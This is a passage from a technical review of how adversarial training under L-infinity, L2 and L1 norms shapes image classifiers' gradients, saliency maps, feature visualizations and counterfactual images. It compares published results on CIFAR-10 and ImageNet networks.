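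The theorem also covers only two classes and one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for several classes and for deep residual networks, but have not proved them. The theorem assumes that training reaches or nearly reaches a minimum, and that weight decay stays comparable in strength to the adversarial term. Its objective exactly matches ordinary adversarial training only for a few simple losses, which do not include cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It also assumes a budget that shrinks to zero, so it does not describe training at 8/255 on a fixed set of 50,000 images.

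### Measurements on deep networks

To test whether the effect holds beyond the theorem, the same paper compares a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s trained at a range of L-infinity budgets, with five random seeds each and the same weight decay. It also examines the ImageNet ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues. On both datasets, the L1 norm of the gradient was well below that of the standard network, even at small budgets that left clean accuracy about the same, and a larger share of the gradient's entries lay below fixed thresholds.

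Neither result separates L-infinity from L2 training, because both depend on the gradient's overall size. In the four-pixel example, the L2 step reduces two entries from 0.5 to 0.41. With a threshold of 0.45, the gradient would then count as half sparse, although its pattern has not changed.

Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem, and it also rose with the L-infinity budget on both datasets. As a control, Lunk and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against L2 attacks. The L1 norm of the gradient varied with robustness, but Hoyer sparsity barely changed and even declined at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay had minimal effect. These results are the most direct evidence that the two norms affect sparsity differently, but they come from one architecture and a small dataset. The L2 networks of Salman and colleagues would allow the same test on ImageNet.

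The paper gives exact Hoyer scores for simpler networks, with a single hidden layer of 4,096 units, that tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10:

| Training | Hoyer sparsity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| standard, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| adversarial, L-infinity | 0.20 |
| the objective from the theorem, L-infinity | 0.22 |

For comparison, 3,072 independent draws of Gaussian noise would score about 0.21. The adversarially trained network's gradients were therefore no more concentrated than noise, though they were more concentrated than the standard network's. In a histogram of gradient entries, the ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at 1/255 has many more values near zero than the standard network, but very few at exactly zero. "Sparse" in this literature usually means that most entries are small compared with the largest.

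The caption of the paper's opening figure could mislead someone choosing a budget. The figure shows saliency maps of a hummingbird from ResNet-50s trained at several L-infinity budgets, and the caption describes the maps as converging to a sparse one as ε decreases. In the experiments, however, larger budgets gave sparser gradients on both datasets. The caption fits the theorem, in which the data and the network grow while ε shrinks. With a fixed dataset and network, lowering ε leads back towards standard training and its noisy maps, so raising the L-infinity budget is the better way to get sparser gradients from an ordinary training run.

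Chalasani and colleagues also found sparser explanations after L-infinity training. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one and multiply it by the difference between the two. L-infinity training raised the Gini index of these maps by 0.06 on MNIST, 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8, 4.7 and 0.6 points. Penalizing the L1 norm of the network's weights instead raised the index by only 0.004, 0.008 and 0.022, so the sparsity in deep networks evidently does not come from having few weights. The two methods performed about equally on tables of mushroom and spam data, where the model was a logistic regression and sparse weights lead directly to sparse explanations.

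Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found a larger effect at a much larger budget. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about 25/255, the Gini index of plain input gradients on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.49 in the standard network to 0.68 in the robust one. Gaussian noise would score about 0.41, close to the standard network's score. But neither group trained an L2 network for comparison, so their figures show that L-infinity training concentrates gradients but not whether L2 training does too.

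### Results that point the other way

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no sign that the norm used in training mattered. Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, the average L1 norm of the gradient was almost perfectly proportional to its average L2 norm, with the same slope for every training method. If L-infinity training made gradients sparser, the L1 norm should have fallen faster than the L2 norm. They suggest that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random values of equal variance, so the two norms rise and fall together whichever one the training penalizes.

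The results may conflict partly because Hoyer sparsity, which depends only on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, changes a lot when that ratio changes slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image, a rise in sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20, as in the frog and ship networks, requires the ratio to fall from about 48.9 to 44.5, or 9%. A reader could easily miss a change that small in a plot of average norms over a wide range of training strengths. A strongly sparse gradient would still be visible in such a plot, so the result suggests that the effect was slight in those small networks.

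In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) directly penalized the L1 norm of the input gradient in a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The L1 penalty seemed to protect against L-infinity attacks somewhat better than an L2 penalty did. The gradients looked different from those of a standard network, but they were not significantly sparser than under the L2 penalty. Ross concluded that sparsity in pixels may be neither fully achievable nor desirable for complex images.

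That result counts against the simple version of the mechanism, because the penalty was the same one that L-infinity training is supposed to imply. The direct penalty may be hard to optimize. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) reports that adding penalties directly to the loss also gave unstructured maps, while adversarial training with the matching attack gave structured ones. Another possibility is that a direct penalty controls the gradient only at the image itself, whereas an attack with a sizeable budget tests the loss some distance away. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and Ross gives no sparsity score to compare with the newer ones.

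The control by Lunk and colleagues deserves more weight than the older null results because it varied the norm of the attack and used a score that doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size appears to vary with the budget and the network, and it may be too small to notice at small budgets.

Ross also found that gradients can become more readable without becoming sparse. On MNIST and a set of house-number photographs, networks trained with an L2 penalty had smoother input gradients than standard networks, and these gradients made more intuitive sense to him. He then showed people images that had been altered to make each network classify them as a different, target digit. People chose the target digit as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the MNIST images made with the penalized network and 2.0% of those made with the standard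 one. For the house numbers, they chose it for 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, but the alterations that fooled the penalized network looked more like real digits.

### Choosing an attack to get a chosen pattern

If each limit on the attack implies a penalty on the gradient, one can choose a gradient pattern and derive the attack from it. Gong and colleagues do this for several patterns. Some of their attacks use a penalty that grows with the size of the perturbation instead of a hard limit.

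| Rule for the attack | Implied penalty on the gradient | Pattern it should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value may move by up to ε | L1 norm | A few bright pixels |
| The change within each patch may have a length of up to ε | Sum of the patches' lengths | A few whole patches |
| Each value moves freely up to a limit, and at a rising cost beyond it | L1 norm plus squared L2 norm | Few pixels, with a steadier choice of which |
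| Changes cost less where human experts do not look | Squared length, weighted towards those areas | Pixels that experts look at |

They trained an EfficientNet, a compact convolutional network, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives some of the results for single-step attacks. DiffROAR measures how much better a map's top-ranked pixels predict the class than its bottom-ranked ones do, so a higher score means a more informative ranking.

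| Implied penalty and its strength | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| L1, 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| L1, 0.05 | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| L1, 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| patches, 0.10 | 50.07 | 2.57 | 86.83 |
| patches, 1.00 | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| L1 0.01 plus squared L2 0.05 | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

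A weak L1 penalty made the maps both sparser and more informative without reducing clean accuracy. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the Gini index by almost nine more points, but it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points and erased most of the gain in DiffROAR. Tuning the budget for sparsity alone would have selected the least accurate network in the table. The most informative maps came from the mixed penalty and were only moderately sparse.

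The number of attack steps also affects sparsity. With the L1 penalty, multi-step attacks gave less sparse maps than single-step attacks, but with the mixed penalty they gave sparser ones. A network trained with PGD may therefore have denser gradients than these figures suggest.

Gong and colleagues applied the fourth rule in the first table to photographs of birds for which experts' eye movements were available. As they strengthened the weighting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The saliency maps look more human because the training used human attention as a target, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that the network processes images of birds as people do.

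### What a sparse map leaves out

A sparse map can leave out relevant pixels. Gong and colleagues also tested artificial images in which they knew the role of each region. Some regions held the features that distinguish the classes, others only showed where the object was, and the rest was background. When the map had to mark only the distinguishing features, L-infinity training roughly doubled its precision, from 16% to 31%, and raised recall from 44% to 65%. But when the map also had to mark the object's location as moderately important, recall fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. The training had suppressed the weaker but still relevant signal, just as the L1 step removed the two pixels with a gradient of 0.5.

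L-infinity training had mixed effects on the stability of the maps. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to images without changing the predicted class, the maps of L-infinity-trained networks changed less than those of standard networks. But relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores, got worse. A high value means that the map changes while the scores hardly do. For plain gradients, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette.

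A penalty on the gradient's size is compatible with this, because it does not directly limit how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next. But the measure is also a ratio, and adversarial training raises it by making the class scores vary less, even if the map is no less steady than before. The ImageNette result is also weak evidence. At a budget of 1/255, that network lost 25.5 points of clean accuracy, while the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues lost 3.75 on the full ImageNet. The ImageNette network's training attack also used steps of 2/255, twice the whole budget.

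As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues blur the activations after an early layer during adversarial training. Relative output stability improved to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST but only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and the Gini index changed by at most 0.01 on all three datasets. They then showed maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave standard networks an average of 2.08, L-infinity-trained ones 2.99, and those with the added blur 3.33. In a side-by-side choice, 58% preferred the blurred version, 27% the plain L-infinity version and 15% the standard one. Some described the plain L-infinity maps as sharper but incomplete, saying they "miss structure around the object". The students saw no maps from L2-trained networks, so the study does not show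 whether they would have liked a less sparse map even more.

A clean, sparse map also does not show that the network has good grounds for predicting a class. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for the hummingbird photograph with respect to two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The standard network's maps were noise, but the L-infinity-trained networks' maps were again sparse and structured, even though the photograph contained neither object.

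## What L2 training does to feature visualizations

Feature visualizations of a standard network look like noise unless the optimization uses an image prior. In 2019, two papers from the same MIT group showed that following the gradients of an L2-trained network can produce recognizable objects without an image prior. These papers made L2-trained networks the usual choice for visualization, although neither systematically compared L2 with L-infinity.

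### Maximizing single coordinates

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet against L2 attacks with a budget of 3. To visualize one coordinate of the representation, they started from random noise or a photograph and took 200 gradient steps of length 1 to increase that coordinate. They also set an L2 budget of 1,000 for changes to the image, but it had no effect because 200 steps of length 1 can move an image at most 200 from where it started. Even an all-black and an all-white image of this size are only 388 apart.

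On the robust network, a given coordinate produced the same recognizable pattern from every starting image. One coordinate added stripes, and another added what the paper calls "red limbs". The test photographs that activated a coordinate most strongly showed the same concept, so the pattern was not just a product of the optimizer. Engstrom and colleagues could also add stripes to a photograph while keeping its content, by stopping the optimization as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others.

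The same procedure easily raised the value of a coordinate in a standard ResNet-50, but the images looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. Images from VGG-16, an older architecture that tends to give better visualizations, looked better but showed no clear concepts, even with random shifts and rotations. The paper includes randomly chosen coordinates as well as selected ones, so the contrast is unlikely to come from picking good examples. It does not measure how many coordinates a person could name.

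*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeated the experiment with L2-trained networks on Restricted ImageNet. It again found clear patterns that persisted across random starting images, both in networks trained with one attack step and in those trained with seven.

### Recovering and blending images

Engstrom and colleagues also tested how much of an image can be recovered from its representation. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and looked for the change δ that minimizes

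‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

using up to 10,000 steps of length 1. On a standard network, the optimizer could match the target's representation almost exactly while the picture still looked like the source. On the robust network, the picture came to resemble the target, whether the source was another photograph or noise.

They then limited the L2 length of δ. A small δ brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but a close match on the robust network required a δ far longer than the training budget of 3. The reconstructions also worked for photographs of classes absent from the training set and for random kaleidoscope patterns, so the representation must hold more information than the network needs to tell its nine training classes apart.

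To blend two images, they averaged the two representations with weights λ and 1 − λ and recovered an image from the result. The robust network produced plausible intermediate objects, while the standard network produced something close to a cross-fade of the two photographs, which was also the optimizer's starting image.

Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, repeated the recovery on smaller datasets and measured the distance between each reconstruction and its original, using features from a separate Inception network. The average distance fell from 30.1 for a standard network to 20.1 for an L2-trained one on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3 to 12.8 on a set of 150 ImageNet classes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same contrast for two much newer kinds of network, CLIP, which learns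 from images paired with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. The robust versions gave recognizable reconstructions, while the original versions gave only adversarial noise.

### Drawing whole classes

Santurkar and colleagues optimized class scores instead of single coordinates. To generate an image of a class, they fitted a normal distribution to low-resolution photographs of that class and drew a random sample, which looks like a coloured blur. They then took 60 gradient steps of length 1 to lower the loss for the class, keeping the image within an L2 distance of 40 from the blur. They applied the same idea to sketches, and to photographs to turn horses into zebras or apples into oranges.

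| Task, at ImageNet size | L2 budget for the image | Steps | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize one coordinate | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Recover or blend images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Turn a photograph into another class | 300 | 500 | 1 |
| Generate a class from a blur | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Translate between two similar classes | 60 | 80 | 0.5 or 1 |

All these images moved much further than the training attacks did. Even a distance of 40 is about 13 times the training budget of 3. Adversarial training directly constrains the network only within the budget around each training image, so it is not obvious why the gradients should stay meaningful so far outside that region. Engstrom and colleagues noticed this too but did not explain it.

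The ImageNet pictures generated with the robust classifier had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score rewards varied images that an Inception classifier labels confidently. The robust classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the Inception features of generated and real images. Its FID was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers and so inflate the Inception Score. A high score from another network is therefore weak evidence that a visualization looks right.

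Boychev ran the same 60-step procedure on a standard network, maximizing the raw class score. He trained the standard and robust networks under the same conditions.

| Dataset and training budget | FID, standard network | FID, L2-trained network | FID, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | 152.3 | 88.3 | 5.4 |
| 150 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, ε = 1.5 | 237.5 | 81.2 | 7.6 |

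The L2-trained networks produced far better feature visualizations, but their clean accuracy was 8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14 points lower on the ImageNet classes. The visualizations were still far from photorealistic.

The gradients of robust classifiers tend to add features a person would recognize, and people who build image generators still use this property. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) improves generated images by running targeted PGD on a robust classifier. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guiding classifier adversarially for the same reason.

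### How ε = 3 became the ImageNet convention

The budget of 3 came from scaling up the 0.5 used for CIFAR-10, not from comparing visualizations. Santurkar and colleagues describe 0.5 as a "relatively standard benchmark" for robustness. They used a budget of 5 for the networks that translate between pairs such as horses and zebras.

They lacked the computing power for a grid search and suggested that someone might later find a more direct method, such as choosing the budget that gives a desired robust accuracy. They also remarked that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 did almost equally well, but they gave no scores or side-by-side pictures to support this, and the comparison covers only a doubling of the budget on small images.

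Other papers give some indirect support. On Restricted ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1, and a year later Engstrom and colleagues used 3 and Santurkar and colleagues used 3.5. All three papers show recognizable class features. But the three groups optimized their images differently, so a modest difference in quality between budgets could easily have gone unnoticed.

Later users often took the value from the networks or training settings they reused. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) gives the L2 budget of its AlexNet as 3/255. The intended budget was probably 3, because the attack took seven steps of 0.5, the settings Engstrom and colleagues used with a budget of 3, and one step of 0.5 is over 40 times longer than 3/255. Boychev chose 1.5 for his 128-pixel images, where scaling up from 0.5 would give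 2.

A budget of 3 is therefore a reasonable starting point that has worked well before, but there is nothing special about that value. It also lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues reached 57.9%, about 18 points below the standard network, so a smaller budget that gave equally clear pictures would be an improvement.

### Do L-infinity-trained networks give worse pictures?

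L-infinity training is enough to make class features appear. Tsipras and colleagues attacked standard, L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks with the same large L2 budget, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Restricted ImageNet. The attacked images often looked like members of another class for both kinds of robust network, but like noisy copies of the originals for the standard networks. The two robust CIFAR-10 networks had similar clean accuracies, 88.4% for L2 and 86.5% for L-infinity. But the paper shows only pictures and reports no scores, so a smaller difference between the norms could go unnoticed.

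Adversarial training under either norm also makes it possible to recover images from a network's representations more accurately. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained a separate generator to turn representations back into images, and measured pixel accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. With the same pair of training losses, adversarial training raised accuracy from 14.5 to 17.2 for AlexNet under L2 and from 18.4 to 21.1 for VGG-16 under L-infinity. Both gains were 2.7 decibels, but the networks differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison of the norms.

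When Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on horses and zebras against L-infinity attacks, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so turning zebras into horses did not work as expected. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since a classifier can separate two classes by their backgrounds without learning much about the animals. The L2-trained classifier gave good translations on the same dataset, but the paper doesn't report the L-infinity budget or either network's clean accuracy. The failed translations are still useful for studying features, because they can reveal that a classifier relies on the background.

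Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. To make a counterfactual image, an optimizer changes a real image to maximize the probability of a chosen class, keeping the change within a fixed budget. They used L2 budgets of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, and ran the optimizer from five random starts of 75 steps each.

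Each network's score is the average of two FIDs, one from test images, with the second most likely class as the target, and one from images outside the normal test distribution. The second set is needed because a network that hardly changes a test image would otherwise get an excellent score. The table shows the scores for L2-bounded images. L2 robust accuracy is measured at a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

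| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 robust accuracy (%) | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2 0.75 | 84.8 | 67.7 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2 1.0 | 80.6 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L-infinity 8/255 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 76.0 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 3 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.4 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
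| The same L-infinity network after one epoch of fine-tuning on L1 and L-infinity attacks | 57.6 | 44.5 | 15.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity network's clean accuracy is almost exactly midway between those of the two L2 networks, but its FID is about eight points worse. This is the best evidence so far that L2 training gives better pictures at equal accuracy, though it comes from one L-infinity network on a dataset of tiny images, with no repeated training runs reported.

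The ImageNet networks are less well matched. The L-infinity network is 4.5 points more accurate, and some of its worse FID may reflect milder training. Most of the gap comes from the unusual starting images, where FID was 34.9 for the L-infinity network and 22.8 for the L2 network. On ordinary test photographs, the scores were 9.1 and 8.4. The L-infinity network did nearly as well as the L2 network when the target class was already a plausible answer, but did worse when the optimizer had to change more of the image.

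None of these comparisons is about single units. There seems to be no published comparison of unit visualizations from L2- and L-infinity-trained networks with matched clean accuracy, and the appendices of the three MIT papers do not contain one. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which mainly examines whether such visualizations are reliable, shows some from an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 but none from an L2-trained network. A detector developed on a standard network's visualizations still distinguished this robust network's visualizations from natural images with 99.19% accuracy, so they keep an artificial look that is easy to detect.

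A proper test has been possible since 2020, when Salman and colleagues released ResNet-50s trained with the same recipe at L2 ε = 3 and L-infinity ε = 4/255. The two models' clean accuracy differs by only one point.

### Why L2 might suit visualization

Two common explanations are that L2 steps keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and that they change many pixels smoothly. Both describe an optimizer's steps, and a visualization involves two separate choices of norm. The first determines the attacks during training and so affects the network's weights. The second determines how the optimizer changes the pixels when it draws the picture after training.

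Suppose the gradient at five neighbouring pixels is (0.1, 2, 3, 2, −0.1), a smooth bump that is near zero at the edges. An L2 step of length 1 changes the pixels by about (0.02, 0.48, 0.73, 0.48, −0.02), so the bump keeps its shape. An L-infinity step uses only the signs of the gradient. Scaled to the same L2 length, it changes the pixels by (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, −0.45), which turns the bump into a block with a hard edge and changes the two outer pixels as much as the central one.

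The first explanation therefore describes the step correctly. The second is partly wrong, because the L-infinity step, not the L2 step, makes a large change to every pixel. An L2 step is smooth only if the gradient is already smooth.

L2 steps are also not enough to produce a good picture. Engstrom and colleagues used identical L2 steps on standard and robust networks, and on the standard ones the steps reproduced the noise in the gradient. L2 steps don't seem to be necessary either. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recovered images from representations with Adam, an optimizer that divides each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Adam's first step is almost the same as a sign step, and later steps also even out the differences between pixels with weak and strong gradients. The reconstructions still showed clear object shapes for the kind of training images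 that the network could learn robustly. In their appendix, Tsipras and colleagues made large changes to images under an L-infinity budget, and class features appeared there too.

The training norm therefore probably matters more, and it affects how smooth the gradient is. In Kim, Seo and Jeon's *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), the CIFAR-10 gradients of L-infinity-trained networks were "very sparse but discontinuous", while those of L2-trained networks were smooth but less sparse. An optimizer that adds up smooth gradients would plausibly draw continuous surfaces and outlines more easily, but Kim and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not make feature visualizations.

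Their measurements do not clearly favour L2 either. They ranked the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image by the gradient, replaced some of them with a constant value, and trained a new network on the altered images. If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels should reduce accuracy a lot, and removing its bottom pixels should reduce it very little. At similar clean accuracy, rankings from L2-trained networks were slightly better at identifying the most important pixels, while those from L-infinity-trained networks were much better at identifying the least important. A visualization may need the most important pixels, but L2 had only a small lead in finding them.

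The results of Boreiko and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the norm used in training needs to match the norm that limits the optimizer. An L-infinity-trained network has had little training against large changes to a few pixels. An optimizer with an L2 budget can make such changes, which may raise the class score without producing anything recognizable. On ImageNet, FID improved almost in step with L2 robust accuracy. Brief fine-tuning raised the L-infinity network's L2 robust accuracy from 18.3% to 44.5%, and its FID then equalled that of the L2-trained network. The fine-tuning also lowered its clean accuracy to the L2-trained network's level, so the result does not show which change improved the pictures.

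L2 robustness cannot be the whole explanation. Boreiko and colleagues compared two larger L2-trained networks on CIFAR-10, with L2 robust accuracies of 81.7% and 79.9%. The slightly less robust network had a much better average FID, 19.1 against 34.9. However, its training had also included images from outside CIFAR-10, which probably improved the half of the score that uses such images as starting points.

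If it matters that the training norm matches the norm used to draw the images, the comparisons so far are biased toward L2-trained networks, because they only score images drawn under L2 or the nearby L1.5 norm. A fair test would train networks under both L2 and L∞ and draw images from each network under both norms. Tsipras and colleagues did this in 2018, but they showed only examples and did not score them. Until someone repeats the test with scores, L2's lead on CIFAR-10 could come from smoother gradients, the L2 steps used to draw the images, or both.

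The norm used to generate a visualization also affects how it looks. Using a single robust ImageNet network, Boreiko and colleagues found that an L2 budget spread changes across the whole image, including background unrelated to the object, while an L1 budget changed a few pixels to unnatural, extreme colours. Someone who saw only the L2 images might conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but part of that impression comes from how the images were generated.

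## What L1 training and norms between L1 and L2 do

An L1 budget limits the sum of all changes to an image, so an attack can change a few pixel values completely if it leaves the rest unchanged. Networks are hard to train against such attacks, and few people have studied the features these networks learn. There is more evidence on using L1, and norms between L1 and L2, to limit the images that an optimizer generates from an already trained network.

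### Large changes to few pixels

The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget changes each value by only about 1/255. On ImageNet, a common budget is 255, which is enough to turn 85 of the 50,176 pixels from black to white, or to change every value by less than half of 1/255. The usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to change even one value from 0 to 1.

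By itself, an L1 budget of 12 would also allow an attack to add 12 to a single pixel value, which would put it outside the range an image can hold. The pixel range therefore matters a lot under L1.

### Why L1 attacks are hard to run well

If the gradient is again (4, −2, 1, 2), the image has values (0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9) and the L1 budget is 1, an attack that ignores the pixel limits adds 1 to the first value. Clipping then cuts the result from 1.7 to 1, so the value moves by only 0.3. The loss rises by 1.2, and 0.7 of the budget is unused.

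A better attack raises the first value by 0.3 and then moves to the next steepest ones, lowering the second by 0.4, raising the fourth by 0.1 and changing the third by the remaining 0.2. That uses the whole budget and raises the loss by 2.4, twice as much. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves that this is the best step within the pixel range. A random pixel value can move 0.5 on average before it reaches the end of that range, so with a budget of 12 the best step changes about 24 values.

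Projection causes a similar loss. Older attacks first shrank the change to fit the L1 budget and then clipped the pixels. Suppose an attack on the same image has moved the first value by 1 and the second by −0.4. Fitting this to a budget of 1 takes 0.2 off each, leaving 0.8 and −0.2, and clipping then cuts the 0.8 to 0.3. An exact projection, which applies both limits at once, gives 0.3 and −0.4, which is closer to the original change. Croce and Hein show that the exact projection takes essentially no more time.

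Their own attack uses it. It starts by changing a fifth of all values and gradually narrows to fewer. The strongest version also spends the first 60% of its steps with three times and then twice the real budget, because good solutions are easier to reach from there. An ensemble built around this attack lowered one published network's L1 robust accuracy from a reported 54.0% to 46.8%, and another's from 59.6% to 7.6%.

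### Training against L1 attacks

Weak attacks also work poorly for training. Croce and Hein cite an earlier attempt at L1 training on CIFAR-10 that gave less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. In their own trials, training with ordinary L1 PGD also tended to end in catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists the attack it was trained on and almost no others. They suspected that ordinary L1 PGD always changes about the same number of pixels, so training leaves out the other perturbations the budget allows. A ResNet-18 trained with their new attack reached 87.1% clean accuracy and 60.3% robust accuracy.

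*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. The paper found that attacks that change only the pixels with the largest gradients produce very sparse perturbations, and that networks trained on these perturbations can stay vulnerable to denser ones. Its proposed fix takes a single step along the full gradient, as an L2 attack would, then projects the result back into the L1 budget.

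When tested at an L1 budget of 12, CIFAR-10 networks trained at 12 had 69.7% clean and 38.2% robust accuracy, those trained at 18 had 78.4% and 48.9%, and those trained at 24 had 76.1% and 50.3%. Raising the training budget from 12 to 18 thus increased clean accuracy, whereas a larger budget usually lowers it. The stated ε of an L1-trained network is a poor measure of how harsh its training was unless one also knows the attack.

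The next table compares ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021). Robust accuracies are at budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
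| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |
| L1 and L-infinity in turn | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 |

At these budgets, L1 training lowers clean accuracy more than L2 training does, but less than L-infinity training does. The L1-trained network is nearly as robust to L2 attacks as the L2-trained network, while the L-infinity-trained network has almost no resistance to L1 attacks.

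### Fine-tuning for several norms

The network in the last row was not trained on L2 attacks, yet it resists them well. A linear classifier shows why. Let m be the margin by which the right class leads. The classifier resists L1 changes of size ε₁ if ε₁ times its largest absolute weight is less than m, and L-infinity changes of size ε∞ if ε∞ times the sum of its absolute weights is less than m. The squared L2 length of the weights is never more than the largest absolute weight times that sum, so a classifier that meets both conditions also resists L2 changes of size √(ε₁ε∞). For CIFAR-10, that is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet budgets of 255 and 4/255, it is 2. Deep networks are not linear, but the measurements are consistent with this result.

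Croce and Hein therefore train on only the two extreme norms. For each batch of images, they pick one of the two attacks at random, favouring the one that has recently fooled the network more often. The method can also quickly fine-tune a network that is already robust. After one pass through ImageNet, an L2-trained ResNet-50 went from 14.0% to 25.4% robust accuracy under L1, while its clean accuracy fell from 58.7% to 56.7%. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 went from 0.0% to 24.0% under L1 and from 17.7% to 41.1% under L2, while its clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The fine-tuning needs a robust network to start from, and gave poor results on a standard one.

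Fine-tuning on L1 attacks alone is just as quick. Three passes through CIFAR-10 raised the L1 robust accuracy of a large L-infinity-trained network from 8.1% to 70.2% and its clean accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, the same fine-tuning brought the L2-trained ResNet-50 to 28.7% L1 robust accuracy and 56.8% clean accuracy.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) increased multi-norm robustness by also penalizing differences between a network's outputs under the two attacks. Its ImageNet ResNet-50 withstood all three kinds of attack on 20.9% of images, compared with 17.8% for Croce and Hein's method, but had lower clean accuracy (55.6% against 58.2%). Croce and Hein's method may be the better choice for someone who cares about features more than security.

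### Counterfactual images as a test of features

A counterfactual image shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to choose another class. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) limited the L2 distance between such images and the originals. The target can also be the class the network already predicts, in which case the image shows what would make the network more confident.

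Boreiko and colleagues asked whether L2 is the right limit for such images. They tried L1 and L1.5, which raises each absolute change to the power 1.5, adds up the results and raises the sum to the power 2/3. For our gradient (4, −2, 1, 2), and ignoring the pixel limits, the best L2 step changes the pixels by amounts in the ratio 4:2:1:2. The best L1.5 step uses the squares of those numbers, 16:4:1:4. The first pixel receives 44% of the total change under L2, 64% under L1.5 and all of it under L1.

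PGD does not suit L1.5 because no efficient projection for it is known. Boreiko and colleagues instead adapted the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, it finds the permitted image that would be best if the network were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. A blend of two permitted images is also permitted, so no projection is needed.

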